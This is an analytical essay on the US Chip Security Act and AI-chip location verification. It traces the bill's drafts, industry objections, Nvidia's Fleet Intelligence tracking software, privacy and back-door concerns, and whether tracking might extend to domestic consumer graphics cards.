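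The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods that had passed. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, said in an interview that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario (Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*). The result depends on assumptions about smugglers, but it is plausible. Checking a million chips once a day takes about 12 messages a second, which one ordinary server could send, whereas BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025.

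CSET concludes that governments could introduce location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Verification would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, though Feldgoise thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. CSET also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Its assessment is more critical than those of most supporters of the bill.

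Its recommendations would make the system more centralised over time. Companies would at first choose their own method, as long as it met the four requirements, and after a trial period BIS could require a particular one. A single organisation would know where each chip was supposed to be, even after several resales. CSET recommends that an independent body certified by BIS run the landmarks, because a chipmaker checking its own customers would have a conflict of interest. Inspectors would follow up the leads.

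### What the bill would require

The bill would apply to "covered" chips and the computers that contain them. The 2025 version, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), defines these as chips under item 3A090 of the export-control list, computers under 4A090, and a few related items. An H100 would be covered, and so would an RTX 4090 gaming card, because its TPP is above 4,800. Read literally, the 2025 bill would require location verification for an RTX 4090 sold in Berlin, although a German can now buy one without a US licence.

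Both main versions cover only chips that go to a foreign country or change hands within one. The 2025 Senate text, on the US Congress website, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Sellers would also have had to tell BIS if a chip had left its intended location or someone had tried to tamper with it, according to Senator Tom Cotton's office.

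The requirement became looser as the bill moved through Congress. A marked-up draft from July 2025, on the House Rules Committee website, sets a one-year deadline and lets sellers meet the requirement without tracking technology. It lists alternatives such as periodic on-site audits and periodic certifications by an American company. An August 2025 version (House Rules Committee, 2025) asks for a mechanism that "permits location verification".

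The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* (2026). The table compares that version with the original.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Export-controlled chips sent abroad | The same general scope |
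| Method | Location verification | One of several, including audits and timed replies; the Commerce Department decides |
| Standard | Techniques that are feasible when the law passes | Reliable checks for diversion "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |

Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, criticises both the delay and the word "periodic" in the committee text (Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The text does not require surprise visits, so an owner could still borrow chips before an audit. Rehman suspects that chip companies lobbied for the longer deadline. The deadline is a maximum, so the department could act sooner.

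In June 2026 Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the defence bill. It has the Commerce Department first assess, in consultation with other departments and the public, which mechanisms could reliably show whether someone had diverted a chip (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Eastland describes the final measure as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that Congress will not insist on timed replies.

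Over 18 months the drafters doubled the deadline, added non-technical alternatives and put in a study, even as smuggling became a bigger scandal. Critics of licensing would expect the requirements to tighten instead. But the 2025 bill also allowed for stricter rules later. According to Cotton's summary, the Commerce Department would spend a year studying other security mechanisms with the Defense Department and could then require them on future chips. Congress would not have to vote again on each one.

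### Supporters and the chip industry

Supporters argue that tracking would let the United States sell more chips abroad. The bill's findings say that better detection of smuggling could lead to more flexible export rules and larger shipments to friendly countries. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said that if the United States was going to export advanced AI chips, it needed "confidence that they don’t end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls the bill a measured response and cites the $2.5 billion Supermicro case. On the left, Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the country to carry a tag.

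The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objected that the technology was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The association and the technology lobby group TechNet also sent Congress a letter against the bill, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

By December 2025 Nvidia was privately demonstrating that it could track its chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the company had built an optional software update that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The update was intended first for the Blackwell generation, and Nvidia was looking into versions for older chips. This weakened the industry's claim that tracking was infeasible, though a demonstration does not prove that the method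 works against a determined smuggler.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's software became a product called Fleet Intelligence. It has been generally available since May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The customer installs an open-source program on each server. The program reads data from the chips and sends it to an online service that Nvidia runs, but it cannot change anything on the chips. Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips also provide cryptographic proof that they are genuine. Older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, work with the software but do not provide this proof.

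On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia will also make physical checks after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

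Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin, exactly how it will verify a location during an audit, or what will happen to a customer that refuses. At the time of the announcement, the software covered just over 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide.

The missing proof on the Hopper generation matters because the owner controls the server and could hide a sale by altering the program to report chips that are no longer there. This is much harder with a chip that signs its own reports. The requirement may therefore work better on new chips than on the H100s and H200s that companies already own.

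In December 2025 customers could choose whether to use the software, and less than a year later Nvidia was making it compulsory for a large group of them. No law required this, but the decision was only partly voluntary, because Congress was investigating the company and was about to finish a tracking bill. It is a fair example for anyone who expects optional controls on hardware to become mandatory.

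### The argument about back doors

In 2025, after American politicians began calling for chips that could report their location, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about back doors, which are hidden ways into a computer that its owner does not control. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

The check needs very little access to the chip. The chip signs a random number, and the exchange shows that a particular chip is within a certain distance of the landmark. It does not reveal what the chip is calculating or give the landmark any control over it. TRT World reports that security specialists think designers can add location checks without exposing customers' data.

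But a program that answers messages from outside may contain mistakes, and attackers look for such programs. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a tracking requirement could weaken systems that run on American chips, both in the United States and in allied countries. Software that customers can read, install and remove is less dangerous than a permanent feature in the chip, but easier for smugglers to defeat.

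Critics have also compared the bill to the Clipper chip. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, supports the bill and correctly replies that Clipper gave the police a way to decrypt conversations, whereas a location check reveals no content. The group also quotes the bill's clause on kill switches and geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area) to reassure people that the law would not impose them. The clause offers that protection only as long as Congress keeps it.

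The same group says that location data would stay with companies, which would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the 2025 bill would have gone further by letting the Commerce Department check the ownership and location of exported chips, record each chip's current location and end user, and require licence holders to supply the information. Officials might not have received a constant feed of data, but they could have requested it.

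### Is tracking a step towards licensing?

The bill does not require a licence to own or run a chip. A tracked chip works wherever it is, and its owner does not need permission to train a model on it.

It does create a duty attached to each exported chip, and probably a record of who has it. This is close to registration in the terms used for domestic rules, and the record would be useful to a government that later wanted to license chips. The technology also overlaps with that of chips that need a licence to run, since both identify each chip and rely on cryptographic signatures. The main difference is that tracking has no meter that stops the chip, which is why the clause on kill switches is important.

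However, the reason for the bill does not fit the slide argument. Congress took up tracking because smugglers were sending chips to China, and it would have had the same reason if nobody had proposed licensing models. But the bill is evidence of controls spreading from paperwork to hardware, since export licences came first and failed to keep track of the chips. Critics could reasonably expect a licence on home computers to follow a similar path if people ignored it.

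Smuggling also gives officials a reason to look at chip sales inside the United States. McGuire points out that American rules do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms there. One such firm, Aivres, was a main supplier to Megaspeed and is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. A chip sold to a company in California would need no tracking mechanism until someone exported it, and a smuggler would not add one. Similarly, ChinaTalk notes that the November rule on rented computing exempts American data centres, and so may encourage Chinese customers to rent in Virginia instead of Malaysia.

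The obvious fix for both problems is to extend the rules to chips sold in the United States. This would not be difficult for large data centres, because there are few of them and their owners keep records. The extension would be the first lasting federal rule on where domestic AI chips are, and it could come from concern about China, with no mention of dangerous models.

### Extending it to American homes

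The Chip Security Act could cover more gaming cards without a new vote, because the 2025 text defines the covered chips by the export-control list, which BIS writes. If BIS lowered the threshold for gaming cards from 4,800 to 3,000 TPP, the tracking requirement would also apply to exported cards as fast as the RTX 4080. If BIS kept the threshold, newer and faster cards would still pass 4,800 over time. The Commerce Department might excuse gaming cards on the ground that tracking them was not "practicable", and Congress could exempt them in the final text.

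Like export-control law, the bill covers only exports and transfers abroad, so it would not apply to a graphics card that a shop in Ohio sells to a customer in Ohio. To extend the requirement to chips that stay in the country, Congress would have to add domestic sale or possession to the bill and choose an agency to enforce it.

It would also have to deal with privacy. A landmark that pings a home computer gets its internet address, which the internet provider can usually match to a household. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get long records of where a person's phone has been. Someone would certainly sue over a register of graphics cards, but the courts might allow it because a desktop computer reveals much less about its owner's movements.

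Even with a law, officials would learn little about home computers from timed replies. A card on an ordinary home connection might take 15 ms to reply to a landmark in the same city, which proves only that the card is within 1,500 km of the landmark. That is enough to show that a card in Ohio is not in China, but a domestic licence would depend on who owned the card and what they ran on it.

Home computers are also often switched off, and people put old cards in drawers. If a tenth of the roughly 9 million graphics cards sold to Americans each year stopped reporting because their owners had replaced them, officials would have to account for 900,000 missing cards, nearly all of them harmless.
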